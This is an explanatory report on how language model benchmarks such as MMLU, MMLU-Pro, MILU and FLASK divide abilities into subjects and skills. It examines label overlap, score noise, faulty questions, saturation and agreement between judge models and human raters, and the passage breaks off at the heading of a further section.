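# Capability taxonomies for evaluating language models: how benchmarks divide abilities, and where the categories overlap or leave gaps

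## What does it mean to divide a language model's abilities into categories?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and generates text. People ask the same model to draft letters, check contracts, write code and explain chemistry, and it may do some of these well and others badly. A capability taxonomy divides what such models can do, or the questions that test them, into named categories. One taxonomy might have categories called "law" and "chemistry", another "logical correctness" and "conciseness". Taxonomies differ in what kind of thing they sort and in where one category ends and the next begins.

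### From answers to capabilities

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each a question or instruction, with a rule for scoring a model's answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks and uses one of them, GSM8K, to illustrate these parts. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its items are grade-school word problems. An answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the stored answer, and the model's score is the percentage of items it gets right.

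Exact matching suits questions with one short correct answer, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review relied on it at least in part. It doesn't work for a summary or a letter of condolence, so some benchmarks use human raters (13.0%) and some use a judge model (17.1%), a second language model that grades the answer. A judge model often works from a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. Researchers also use judge models to sort items into categories.

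A capability is what a model can do across many test items, including items it has never been given. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls it a construct, the social scientist's word for a quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. People mostly want to know whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on one particular set of problems, so they have to infer the capability from the score.

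Inferring a model's abilities from its answers can go wrong in either direction. A model may answer correctly without having the ability, perhaps because the test questions appeared in its training text. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021) describe a subtler case in *QA Dataset Explosion*, where a question seems to test whether the model knows what a pronoun refers to but contains a word that, in that dataset, usually goes with the first answer option. A model that has learned this pattern can answer correctly without understanding the pronoun. They conclude that whether a question requires a skill depends on both the question and the rest of the dataset.

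Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* that a model may fail a reasoning item because of its reasoning, its memory or attention, or how it coordinates them. A model can also solve the problem but format its answer incorrectly. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed ask for structured output, such as JSON (a data format for software), on at least some items.

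Perhaps for this reason, some recent taxonomies claim little about what goes on inside a model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) defines a capability as a named behaviour that can be observed in at least one application, is captured by a declared measure, and can differ between models. It calls its taxonomy a "bookkeeping device". Fang and colleagues borrow terms such as memory and attention from human psychology, but do not assume that a model that scores well on "memory" has anything like human memory.

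### Subject, skill and format

Suppose someone pastes a lease into a chat window and writes, "Tell my flatmate in three bullet points whether we lose the deposit if we move out in May." The request's subject, or field of knowledge, is housing law. Answering it takes several skills, where a skill is an operation that a task requires or a quality that its answer needs. The model has to find the right clause, apply it to a date in May, and be brief enough that the flatmate reads to the end. The request also tests format-following, which means producing output in the layout or data structure that the instruction specifies, in this case three bullet points.

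Suppose a user asks a language model to explain a clause in a lease in three bullet points. One benchmark could classify this request under law, another under comprehension and logical correctness, and a third could check only the number of bullets. Each would describe the request accurately, but their scores would favor different models, since a model can read the lease correctly and reply in two paragraphs, or write three bullets about the wrong clause.

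The distinction between skill and format is not sharp. Conciseness is visible on the page, as a bullet point is, yet *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) counts both conciseness and readability as skills. As a rough test, a requirement is a format if the instruction spells it out, as "three bullet points" does, rather than leaving someone to judge a quality such as "short enough for my flatmate".

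Papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Many use "domain" where this report uses "subject", and Rogers and colleagues found that some papers use "domain" to mean a topic and others to mean a genre. Programming, for example, is a topic that can appear in different genres, such as forum posts and encyclopedia articles. In *FoFo* (Xia, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a domain is a line of work in which someone might use an AI system, such as healthcare or marketing.

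"Format" is ambiguous too. Rogers and colleagues use it for how a test poses questions and collects answers. Given a passage stating that Einstein was born in 1879, a test can ask for his birth year and have the model copy it from the passage, pick it from two options, or write it freely. Multiple choice is a convenience for the tester. Xia and colleagues use "format" for the layout a user wants, such as a medical prescription with the drugs in a table and the lifestyle advice in bullets, and they test whether the model follows it.

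People can also look up benchmark items by practical use. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool for retrieving them and tests it with queries about topics, skills and everyday tasks such as "studying for the SAT". Such a task combines many subjects and skills, so it does not replace topic or skill categories.

### Choices in drawing up a taxonomy

A taxonomy can be a flat list or a hierarchy. Sugawara and Aizawa (2016), in *An Analysis of Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension*, used a flat list of ten skills. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) divides 6 broad subjects into 64 narrow ones, adapted in part from the Dewey Decimal system; mathematics and statistics, for example, are both under science. A hierarchy lets a reader see a model's broad result and then look for the narrow categories where it is weak. But each narrow category needs enough test items to measure it. Zhang, Gong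 and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, split mathematical ability into 35 parts and compared their estimate of models' ability in each part with the models' accuracy on the items linked to it. The weak correlations were in parts with fewer than ten items.

In some hierarchies, the lower layers are meant to support the higher ones, not subdivide them. Fang and colleagues arrange 14 broad capabilities in three layers of this kind. They place memory below language comprehension, for example, because a reader has to remember earlier sentences to make sense of later ones. The evidence for the layers comes from research on people, and Fang and colleagues say their procedure does not independently validate the proposed dependencies.

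A label is a category that someone assigns to an item, and an item can have more than one. With one label per item, every item counts once and the category scores average out to the total. But real items seldom fit a single label. Sugawara and Aizawa labelled 120 questions about children's stories using a list of ten skills, and allowed each question as many skills as it seemed to need. "Where did the princess wander to after escaping?" needed several: working out who "she" was, putting events in order, untangling a complex sentence, and knowing that climbing out of a tower window counts as escaping. Of the 120 questions, 63% needed two or more skills, and 9% needed none of the ten. Using several labels describes such questions better, but makes it harder to attribute a failure to any one skill.

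Labels can be graded rather than yes-or-no. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each test item's demands on 19 dimensions from 0 to 5. For each dimension, it fits a curve to a model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time, assuming the item's other demands are lower. Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model from 2024, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

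Researchers can write the categories in advance or derive them from data. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which introduced the benchmark HELM, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) first set out the uses and measures that might matter, then chose which to test. Zhang and colleagues derived their categories largely from data. They had a language model name the abilities that each benchmark item tests, pooled the names, organised them with the help of school curricula, and had experts revise the result.

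Researchers can also derive categories from scores, ignoring the wording of the items. If the same models tend to do well or badly on a group of benchmarks, a statistical procedure can estimate a latent factor, an unobserved variable that accounts for the correlation. As Kearns explains, an exploratory analysis infers from the data which benchmarks belong to which factor, while in a confirmatory analysis the researcher fixes at least part of that grouping beforehand and checks how well it fits. A taxonomy that starts from existing items or scores can contain only what somebody has already thought to test. A list written in advance can include categories that have no tests yet, which Liang and colleagues consider a reason to write one.

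### What the categories are for

Categories are most often used to show strengths and weaknesses that an average hides. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of that year, averaged 43.9%, but its subject scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, where guessing would earn 25%. Those figures are long out of date, but they show why a developer would want the breakdown.

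Categories also let researchers check what a benchmark covers. Two benchmarks with the same declared purpose can differ a good deal in the share of items that falls into each category. Sugawara and Aizawa compared their 120 story questions with 80 from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. Working out what a pronoun or similar expression refers to mattered in 57.5% of the story questions and 6.2% of the SQuAD questions, while common sense mattered in 49.2% of the story questions and 86.2% of the SQuAD questions. Both sets test "reading comprehension", but a system could do well on one for reasons that would not help it much on the other.

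People choosing a model are the other audience. Xia and colleagues found that models with similar overall format-following scores could differ markedly within a single domain, so a hospital would do better to look at the healthcare score than the overall score. Ye and colleagues likewise offer their skill scores as a guide to choosing a model for a particular situation.

### Construct validity

The hospital's choice is sound only if the healthcare figure reflects an ability to handle healthcare formats. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to justify tests for things they could not check directly, such as personality. Construct validity has to be supported by evidence, but only 53.4% of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues offered any for their own benchmark.

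Part of that evidence is how closely tests agree. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should tend to be above average on the other. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less closely. If MATH scores correlated as strongly with scores on a history quiz as with FrontierMath scores, there would be little reason to speak of mathematical ability rather than of doing well on benchmarks in general.

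Scores on test items should correlate strongly within a category and less strongly between categories. The second condition is hard to test in language models because larger models tend to do better on most things. Kearns warns that a factor that looks like an ability may instead reflect model size. A high correlation between two categories therefore doesn't prove that they are the same ability, but whoever separated them still has to show that they differ.

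### From reading skills to cognitive faculties

The skill lists began with reading tests. In 2016, Sugawara and Aizawa listed ten skills to find out what reading systems could and could not understand. In 2021, Rogers and colleagues reorganised such lists under inference, retrieval, interpreting the input, modelling the world that a text describes, and reasoning in several steps. MMLU (2020) was divided by subject, with questions from school, university and professional examinations. HELM (2022) organised its tests by use and scored them for qualities such as fairness and robustness as well as accuracy. FLASK (2023) reworked the categories of Rogers and colleagues into twelve skills suited to open-ended instructions. FoFo (2024) split instruction following into content and format and tested only the format. Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 draw on the study of human cognition instead. *A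 Definition of AGI* takes ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that grew out of mental testing. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in work at Google DeepMind, also arrive at ten categories, which they call cognitive faculties. The three-layer scheme of Fang and colleagues followed in July 2026, with 14 capabilities and 91 subskills.

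## How does MMLU divide knowledge by subject?

MMLU's 57 subjects run from Abstract Algebra to World Religions. Every question has four answer options, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right.

### Where the questions and their labels came from

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for exams such as the United States Medical Licensing Examination, questions from undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. Hendrycks and colleagues report 15,908 questions in all. Five per subject are worked examples that can go in the prompt before a test question, 1,540 are for adjusting a model's settings, and 14,079 form the test set. These add up to 15,904, four fewer than the reported total. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) list the size of every subject in *Are We Done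 with MMLU?* and count 14,042 test questions.

MMLU assigns each question to a subject based on the question's source. Practice questions for the North American licensing exam in psychology went into Professional Psychology, while questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take, went into High School Psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues do not describe anyone judging what ability each question needs.

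MMLU's sample question for College Biology tests both genetics and arithmetic. One person in 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive gene, and the model has to work out what share of the population carries the gene without developing the disease. A rule from population genetics implies that one gene copy in 20 is the harmful version, so the carriers are 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38 in 400. If a model knows the rule but gets the multiplication wrong, the mistake lowers its biology score.

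A question's layout can also affect scores. Each Moral Scenarios question presents two short stories and asks in which the narrator does something clearly wrong, with options such as "Wrong, Not wrong". Hendrycks and colleagues note that this format substantially reduced the performance of UnifiedQA, one of the models they tested, so its low score there is weak evidence about its grasp of morality.

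### Level words in the subject names

Twenty-five of the 57 subject names include a level of education: one elementary, 14 high school, six college and four professional. These 25 subjects contain about half of the test questions. The other 32 names give no level, although the subjects differ in level too. For example, Abstract Algebra covers university material and Conceptual Physics tests simple principles.

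The list therefore mixes two dimensions, field and level, and covers only some combinations. Mathematics appears at elementary, high-school and college level, while psychology appears at high-school and professional level but not at college level. The three subjects with "history" in their names are all high-school subjects, while the main law subject is professional. If a model does better on history than on law, the cause may be the field, or it may be that school exams are easier than bar exams. MMLU has no high-school law or professional history subject that would help separate these explanations.

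### The "other" group and overlapping subjects

Hendrycks and colleagues place each subject in one of four groups. By Gema and colleagues' count, the groups have these sizes:

| Group | Subjects | Test questions | Share of test set | Largest subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 19 | 3,153 | 22.5% | Elementary Mathematics (378) |
| Humanities | 13 | 4,705 | 33.5% | Professional Law (1,534) |
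| Social sciences | 12 | 3,077 | 21.9% | Professional Psychology (612) |
| Other | 13 | 3,107 | 22.1% | Miscellaneous (783) |

"Other" takes the subjects that do not fit the first three groups or that lack thousands of freely available questions. Medicine is the largest part of it. Seven of its subjects, including Virology and Nutrition, concern health and supply 1,505 questions, while four concern business and supply 719. The four group scores do not show how well a model handles medicine, because "Other" combines it with unrelated subjects and Anatomy is in STEM. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) splits the group into medical subjects, business subjects and a remainder made up of Global Facts and Miscellaneous. Miscellaneous ranges over agriculture, rough numerical estimation and pop culture, and one of its questions asks which of four meals takes the most land to produce.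 This range makes it hard to tell what a model with a poor score in Miscellaneous is bad at.

Some subjects overlap. The sample question for Jurisprudence is about John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment that would fit equally well in Philosophy. MMLU classifies Public Relations as a social science but Marketing as "other". Gema and colleagues traced many questions to their sources and found that both College Medicine and Clinical Knowledge contain material from the same textbook on the biochemistry of sports performance.

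### How subject size weights the overall score

MMLU's overall score pools all the test questions, so each subject counts in proportion to its number of questions. Professional Law has 1,534 questions, 10.9% of the test set, while ten subjects, including College Chemistry and Computer Security, have exactly 100 each. A ten-point improvement on Professional Law raises the overall score by 1.1 points, while the same improvement on College Chemistry raises it by 0.07 points. If the overall score were the plain average of the 57 subject scores, either improvement would raise it by 0.18 points.

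The five largest subjects (Professional Law, Moral Scenarios, Miscellaneous, Professional Psychology and High School Psychology) make up 31% of the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues state only one rule on size, a minimum of 100 test questions per subject, so sizes above that minimum probably depended on how many free questions were available.

Group scores have the same problem. Professional Law and Moral Scenarios together make up 52% of the humanities questions. GPT-3 did especially badly on both, which lowered its humanities score to 40.8%. A reader could easily mistake that figure for a measure of how well the model knows history and philosophy, and might not notice that the group has no subject for literature, music or art.

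### Noise in a single subject's score

A score on 100 questions is only an estimate of the model's ability in the subject, because another 100 questions would have produced a slightly different score. If the questions are like random draws from all those an examiner might set, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. For a model at 80% on 100 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 19 times in 20 the true figure lies within two standard errors of the score, so here it could be anywhere from 72% to 88%. On Professional Law the standard error at the same accuracy is 1 point, and on the whole test set it is 0.3.

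Comparing many small subjects makes it easier to mistake chance for a difference in ability. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in all ten of the 100-question subjects, chance alone would still separate its best and worst scores by about 12 points on average, and a chart of the scores would seem to show strengths and weaknesses.

GPT-3's scores on College Mathematics (35.0%) and Elementary Mathematics (29.9%) are too close to show a real difference. Hendrycks and colleagues take the higher college score as one sign that GPT-3 learns topics in an unusual order, but College Mathematics has 100 questions and Elementary Mathematics has 378, so the 5.1-point difference has a standard error of about 5.3 points. GPT-3's 47.4% on College Medicine is well above its Elementary Mathematics score, though that comparison changes the field as well as the level.

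### Faulty questions cluster by subject

The formula assumes that the questions are sound. To check this, 14 experts working with Gema and colleagues examined 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. They marked unclear questions, unclear options, questions with no correct option or more than one, and questions whose recorded answer was wrong. From the resulting set, MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error.

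The errors are spread unevenly across subjects. Virology had 57 faulty questions out of 100, Logical Fallacies 26, College Chemistry 25 and Professional Law 18, while nine subjects had none. Because the subjects follow the sources of their questions, a mistake in copying from one source can damage a whole subject. Many Logical Fallacies questions lost the instruction to name the fallacy, leaving only an argument. Some Business Ethics questions ask which of several statements are correct but include only the last statement. Professional Law questions are based on American law, often without stating this.

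Flawed questions can lower a subject score and make it look as if models lack knowledge. Ten leading models of 2024 all scored between 55% and 60% on Virology, but between 86% and 93% on the Virology questions without errors.

Gema and colleagues also stress that removing faulty questions changes the ranking of models. Llama 3.1 405B was eighth of those ten on the full Virology subject and joint first on the sound questions. The audit gives good reason to distrust the old Virology scores, but it gives little basis for a new ranking, because only 43 sound questions remained and first and last place were three answers apart.

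### Fourteen categories in MMLU-Pro

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) merged the 57 subjects into 14 categories and dropped the level words from their names. The category sizes show where many of the subjects went. Philosophy began with 2,012 questions, exactly the combined size of MMLU's Philosophy, Formal Logic, Logical Fallacies, Moral Disputes, Moral Scenarios and World Religions. Business began with 437, which matches Business Ethics, Management and Marketing, so Professional Accounting must have gone elsewhere. *MMLU-Pro* kept an "other" category, which was initially the largest of the 14, with 2,340 questions. Its size suggests that it absorbed accounting, geography, politics and sociology as well as Miscellaneous.

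Wang and colleagues then ran eight small models on MMLU and removed every question that more than four answered correctly. This removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. They added 5,222 questions from a website of worked science problems and from two existing benchmarks, and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten. Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering make up 39% of the resulting 12,032 questions, up from 15% of the starting MMLU questions.

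So the same subject name can refer to different material in the two benchmarks. MMLU's only engineering subject is Electrical Engineering, with 145 questions. MMLU-Pro has 969 engineering questions, 93% of them from the website. GPT-4o, the best model Wang and colleagues tested in 2024, scored 55.0% on engineering and 72.6% overall. They attribute the low engineering scores largely to the long calculations in the new questions. All of MMLU-Pro's law questions come from MMLU, so a comparison of a model's engineering and law scores is partly a comparison of two question sources.

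MMLU-Pro also changed the skills being tested. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before answering, its score rose by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on MMLU. MMLU-Pro's larger categories do reduce noise, however. The smallest, history, has 381 questions, so its standard error at 80% accuracy is 2 points, half that of a 100-question subject.

### Culture labels and subject lists for other languages

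Developers often translate MMLU to test models in other languages. Singh and colleagues asked how much of the benchmark depends on knowing a particular culture. They kept the subject list and added labels for questions that require knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. At least three annotators read each of 2,850 questions, 50 per subject, and a question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators applied a label.

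By this measure, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive, including 68% of the humanities questions and about 3% of the STEM questions. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were for Western culture, and most of the Western-culture questions concerned the United States. For a user in Nairobi or Hanoi, a translated humanities score may therefore mainly measure how well a model knows the United States in the user's language.

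Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest, then compared each ranking with the one on all 2,850 questions. The models changed rank an average of 5.7 times per language on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 times on the rest. Some of this difference would be expected even if the labels were arbitrary, because the questions without cultural content make up 72% of the full set, and the culturally sensitive subset is much smaller and therefore noisier.

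The accuracy figures can also mislead. Models did better overall on the culturally sensitive questions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the large share of humanities and social science questions among them, because models were generally stronger in those fields. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language, models did worse on the culturally sensitive ones.

*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses a new list of 41 subjects in eight domains. Its questions come from more than 1,500 Indian exams and cover ten Indian languages and English. About 45% of the questions already had accurate topic labels from the exam websites. A language model named topics for the rest, then software grouped similar topics and the researchers merged the groups by hand. Unlike MMLU and MMLU-Pro, MILU has no "other" domain.

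Benchmarks classify the same subjects differently. History belongs to the humanities in MMLU, has its own category in MMLU-Pro, and is a social science in MILU. MILU also groups law with public administration and government schemes, and its health domain includes Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. In 2024, models did worse on MILU's arts and humanities than on its science subjects, the reverse of what Singh and colleagues found on MMLU. MILU's content probably explains much of this difference, since its arts questions cover Indian dance, festivals and architecture.

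MILU's coverage is less local in some languages than in others. Verma and colleagues translated questions from the English set so that every language would have at least 100 questions per subject. Translations make up less than 1% of the Hindi questions but 83% of the Punjabi ones.

### Saturation

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that leading models routinely exceeded 90% by July 2026. Some developers no longer report the score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, but cautions that developers may omit a benchmark because of cost or marketing.

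A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to distinguish statistically. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) applies an index of saturation to 60 benchmarks. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the index as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the top models' scores, usually the top five, divided by the standard error of that gap. A gap equal to its standard error gives 0.37, which counts as moderate saturation. Values of at least 0.7 count as high, and values of at least 0.9 as very high. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, and notes that a benchmark this saturated can still serve as a coarse filter.

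The same formula shows why subject scores saturate before the overall score does. If two models score 91% and 89% and their errors are independent, the two-point gap on all 14,042 questions is more than five times its standard error, and the index is practically zero. On a single subject with 100 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 4.2 points, so the index is 0.8. MMLU can therefore still separate these two models overall, but it can't show which is better at chemistry.

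Faulty questions also make it harder to compare a strong model's scores across subjects. As a model's accuracy rises above 90%, they are likely to cause a growing share of its few remaining mistakes. Its lowest-scoring subjects may simply be the ones with the most errors in the answer key, such as Virology.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) classes MMLU as saturated and describes MMLU-Pro as its harder successor, but MMLU-Pro's top score in 2024, 72.6%, is too old to show how much room for improvement remains. MMLU-Pro's larger categories should keep subject comparisons usable for longer. At 90% accuracy, two models would need to differ by a little over 4 points on its history questions for the gap to exceed two standard errors, compared with 8.5 points on a 100-question MMLU subject.

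## How does FLASK divide abilities by skill?

FLASK scores each answer separately on each of the main skills that the item requires, whereas MMLU marks each answer only as right or wrong in one subject. Ye and colleagues designed FLASK in 2023 for open-ended instructions, whose answers can be accurate but badly organised.

### Four abilities and twelve skills

FLASK's twelve skills fall under four broader abilities. People and judge models worked from the same definitions when they scored answers.

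| Ability | Skill | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Logical Thinking | Logical Robustness | Reasons in steps that hold generally and don't contradict each other, including in unusual cases |
| | Logical Correctness | Reaches the right final answer, where the instruction has a definite one |
| | Logical Efficiency | Reasons without redundant steps; for code, also avoids needless computing time |
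| Background Knowledge | Factuality | Uses relevant, accurate facts and supports them with evidence |
| | Commonsense Understanding | Fits how the everyday world works, including space and likely outcomes |
| Problem Handling | Comprehension | Meets the stated and unstated requirements of the instruction |
| | Insightfulness | Offers something original |
| | Completeness | Covers enough ground in enough detail |
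| | Metacognition | Admits uncertainty and the limits of the model's own ability |
| User Alignment | Readability | Is clear and well organised |
| | Conciseness | Leaves out unnecessary information |
| | Harmlessness | Avoids bias and anything that could endanger someone |

FLASK uses some skill names in an unusual sense. Comprehension includes carrying out every part of a request, so a model that understood the request but skipped a part loses marks. Metacognition ordinarily means thinking about one's own thinking, but a scorer can see only what the model acknowledges in its answer. Under the metacognition rubric, a model gets 1 for responding incorrectly and confidently to an uncertain question, 4 for attempting an answer while stating its limitations, and the full 5 only if it declines to answer and explains why.

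### From existing question to scored item

FLASK takes its items from existing datasets. Ye and colleagues report 1,740 items from 122 datasets in one place and 1,700 from 120 in another, and their breakdown by difficulty adds up to 1,700. Four collections of open-ended instructions (Self-Instruct, WizardLM, Koala and Vicuna) supply 724 of the items. MMLU supplies 57, the same as its number of subjects, and most of the other datasets supply fewer than ten. Each item has a reference answer that scorers use for comparison. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for datasets that had none.

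GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, also labelled the items. It selected the three most essential skills for each item from the twelve definitions, based on the instruction and the reference answer. The researchers shuffled the definitions every time because their order affected the selection.

GPT-4 also placed each item in one of ten domains, FLASK's word for subjects: Humanities, Language, Social Science, History, Culture, Technology, Coding, Math, Natural Science and Health. It also assigned one of five difficulty levels, which run from everyday knowledge through school and university knowledge to professional expertise. For example, one level 1 question asks for the usual name for a second-year college student. Difficulty mostly depends on how specialised the required knowledge is, although under the guidelines for mathematics and coding it also depends on the number of reasoning steps.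 The labelling code is public in the repository FLASK (2023), so a company could label its own test questions in the same way.

The judge model reads each answer alongside the instruction, the reference answer and the rubrics for the item's three skills. It comments on each skill, then scores each from 1 to 5. It is prompted to score each skill independently of the others, but it may not always do so.

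FLASK's labelling guidelines include a level 5 example about a nightclub on a pier. Parts of the building wobbled for months, officials cited the club for safety violations, and the manager ignored complaints. The pier then collapsed and killed 28 people. The manager is charged with involuntary manslaughter and argues that a failure to act is not enough to convict him. The task is to predict the court's decision. Law belongs to FLASK's Social Science domain. Suppose GPT-4 picks Logical Correctness, Factuality and Comprehension as the relevant skills, and the reference answer is a conviction. A model that predicts a conviction but gets a minor point of law wrong might score 5 for Logical Correctness because the final answer is right, 3 for Factuality because the background is only generally accurate, and 5 for Comprehension.

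Each score counts towards the model's average for that skill, and towards its results for Social Science and for level 5. A single overall score would have hidden the fact that the model reached a sound verdict but was weak on the law. But if the model had taken two pages to reach that verdict, these scores might not show it, because Conciseness was not among the three skills scored.

### Do people agree with GPT-4's labels?

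Ye and colleagues recruited ten students from KAIST, a South Korean university, to check GPT-4's labels on 200 items, with three students per item. The students accepted 95.22% of the skill labels and 81.32% of the domain labels. Their difficulty ratings had a linear correlation of 0.774 with GPT-4's.

The difficulty figure is the most convincing of the three because the students chose a level themselves. For skills, they saw the three that GPT-4 had picked and entered "N/A" if one was irrelevant. Accepting a label is easier than choosing one independently. The procedure also had no step for naming a skill that GPT-4 had missed, so a student who agreed that Readability matters in a wedding speech but thought Insightfulness matters more could record only the agreement.

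Some skills are also hard to reject. Ye and colleagues note that Readability and Comprehension could apply to almost any instruction, so a program that chose them every time would probably have most of its labels accepted. In a stricter test, people would pick three skills from the full list without seeing GPT-4's choices. Agreement by chance would be low, since two random picks of three would share only 0.75 skills on average. Without such a test, the 95.22% acceptance rate is good evidence that GPT-4 rarely chose an irrelevant skill, but weak evidence that it found the three most important ones.

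Students rejected almost one domain label in five, possibly because each item gets only one domain. FLASK puts ethics under Humanities, business under Social Science and management under Technology, so a question about a manager's ethical duties could reasonably go under any of the three.

### Do people agree with GPT-4's scores?

The same students scored the answers that four models (GPT-3.5, Bard, Vicuna and Alpaca) gave to the 200 items, without knowing which model wrote which answer. GPT-4's skill scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.680 with theirs. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same things, and 1 means an identical order. When GPT-4 gave each answer a single overall score instead, the correlation was 0.641.

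This comparison favours the skill scores because Ye and colleagues calculated the second correlation by using GPT-4's overall score as its score for every skill. If a student scored an answer 5 for correctness and 2 for conciseness, one overall score could not match both. Even with this advantage, scoring by skill raised the correlation by only 0.039, so the better reason to use skill scores is the extra detail they provide.

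Ye and colleagues also measured how well the scorers agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same answer. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the answers at random. For numerical scores, researchers often measure disagreement by the squared difference, so scores of 5 and 3 count as four times the disagreement of scores of 5 and 4. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

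| Skill | Agreement among people (alpha) | Agreement among three GPT-4 runs (alpha) | Correlation between people and GPT-4 (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Correctness | 0.730 | 0.925 | 0.896 |
| Metacognition | 0.581 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| Logical Robustness | 0.569 | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Commonsense Understanding | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.816 |
| Harmlessness | 0.552 | 0.738 | 0.755 |
| Logical Efficiency | 0.500 | 0.776 | 0.640 |
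| Completeness | 0.467 | 0.794 | 0.656 |
| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.784 | 0.747 |
| Insightfulness | 0.363 | 0.685 | 0.587 |
| Comprehension | 0.296 | 0.803 | 0.575 |
| Conciseness | 0.296 | 0.656 | 0.507 |
| Readability | 0.089 | 0.329 | 0.223 |
| Overall | 0.488 | 0.835 | 0.732 |

The students' disagreement on Readability was 91% of what random scores would have produced. Ye and colleagues think the User Alignment skills are more subjective. That is plausible for Readability and Conciseness, but agreement on Harmlessness was above average.

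The alpha for Readability may also have been lowered by how little the answers varied in readability. In the full benchmark, GPT-4 gave every model an average readability score between 4.4 and 4.9. If nearly every answer is readable, people have few real differences to agree on. Suppose two people each give 5 to a random 90% of answers and 4 to the rest. They will give the same score to about 82% of the answers, but alpha will be close to zero because their few 4s rarely fall on the same answers.

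One student's readability score did not predict another's well. Averaging over many answers can remove random noise, but GPT-4's readability scores correlated only weakly with the students', so even a stable average might mostly reflect GPT-4's preferences. A small difference between two models' readability scores therefore means little. The low agreement on Comprehension may matter more, because GPT-4 assigned that skill more often than any other.

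GPT-4 can agree with itself and still score answers wrongly. When GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4 each scored the same answers, alpha fell to 0.471 overall and to 0.339 for Logical Robustness. Ye and colleagues suspect that the judges differed in reasoning ability. With Claude as the judge, open models such as Vicuna came much closer to the leading commercial models on logic and factuality, but the students' ratings contradicted this.

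### What the scores showed in 2023

Vicuna and WizardLM were imitation models, made by training an open model on answers from GPT-3.5. Some researchers had reported that such models nearly matched the originals, based on which answers people or judge models preferred overall. FLASK's skill scores showed where they fell short:

| Skill | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna 13B | WizardLM 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4.86 | 4.65 | 4.72 |
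| Conciseness | 4.56 | 4.36 | 4.45 |
| Factuality | 3.90 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Logical Correctness | 3.77 | 2.57 | 2.70 |

Ye and colleagues concluded that the imitation models had learned GPT-3.5's style but not its reasoning or knowledge. The gap in Logical Correctness is convincing because it exceeds a full point on the skill that people scored most consistently. The match in Readability is less convincing. All the models scored near the top of the scale, and the students barely agreed on the scores, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

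Skills also improved at different rates as model size increased. Ye and colleagues compared four versions of Tülu, an open model, with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger versions were much better at the logical skills but only slightly better at Readability and Harmlessness. Insightfulness nearly levelled off after 13 billion parameters, and Metacognition after 7 billion. Higher Metacognition scores were still possible, because the largest Tülu scored 3.03 while Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model of similar size with different training, scored 4.05.

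The way a model writes can also lower its skill scores. Ye and colleagues trained a model on Flan V2, a dataset with mostly short answers, and it scored lower than comparable models on most skills. On items whose reference answers were shorter than five words, the gap narrowed, especially for Logical Thinking and User Alignment. They concluded that the model had trouble writing long answers but did not necessarily lack the underlying abilities.

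### Where the scheme is strained

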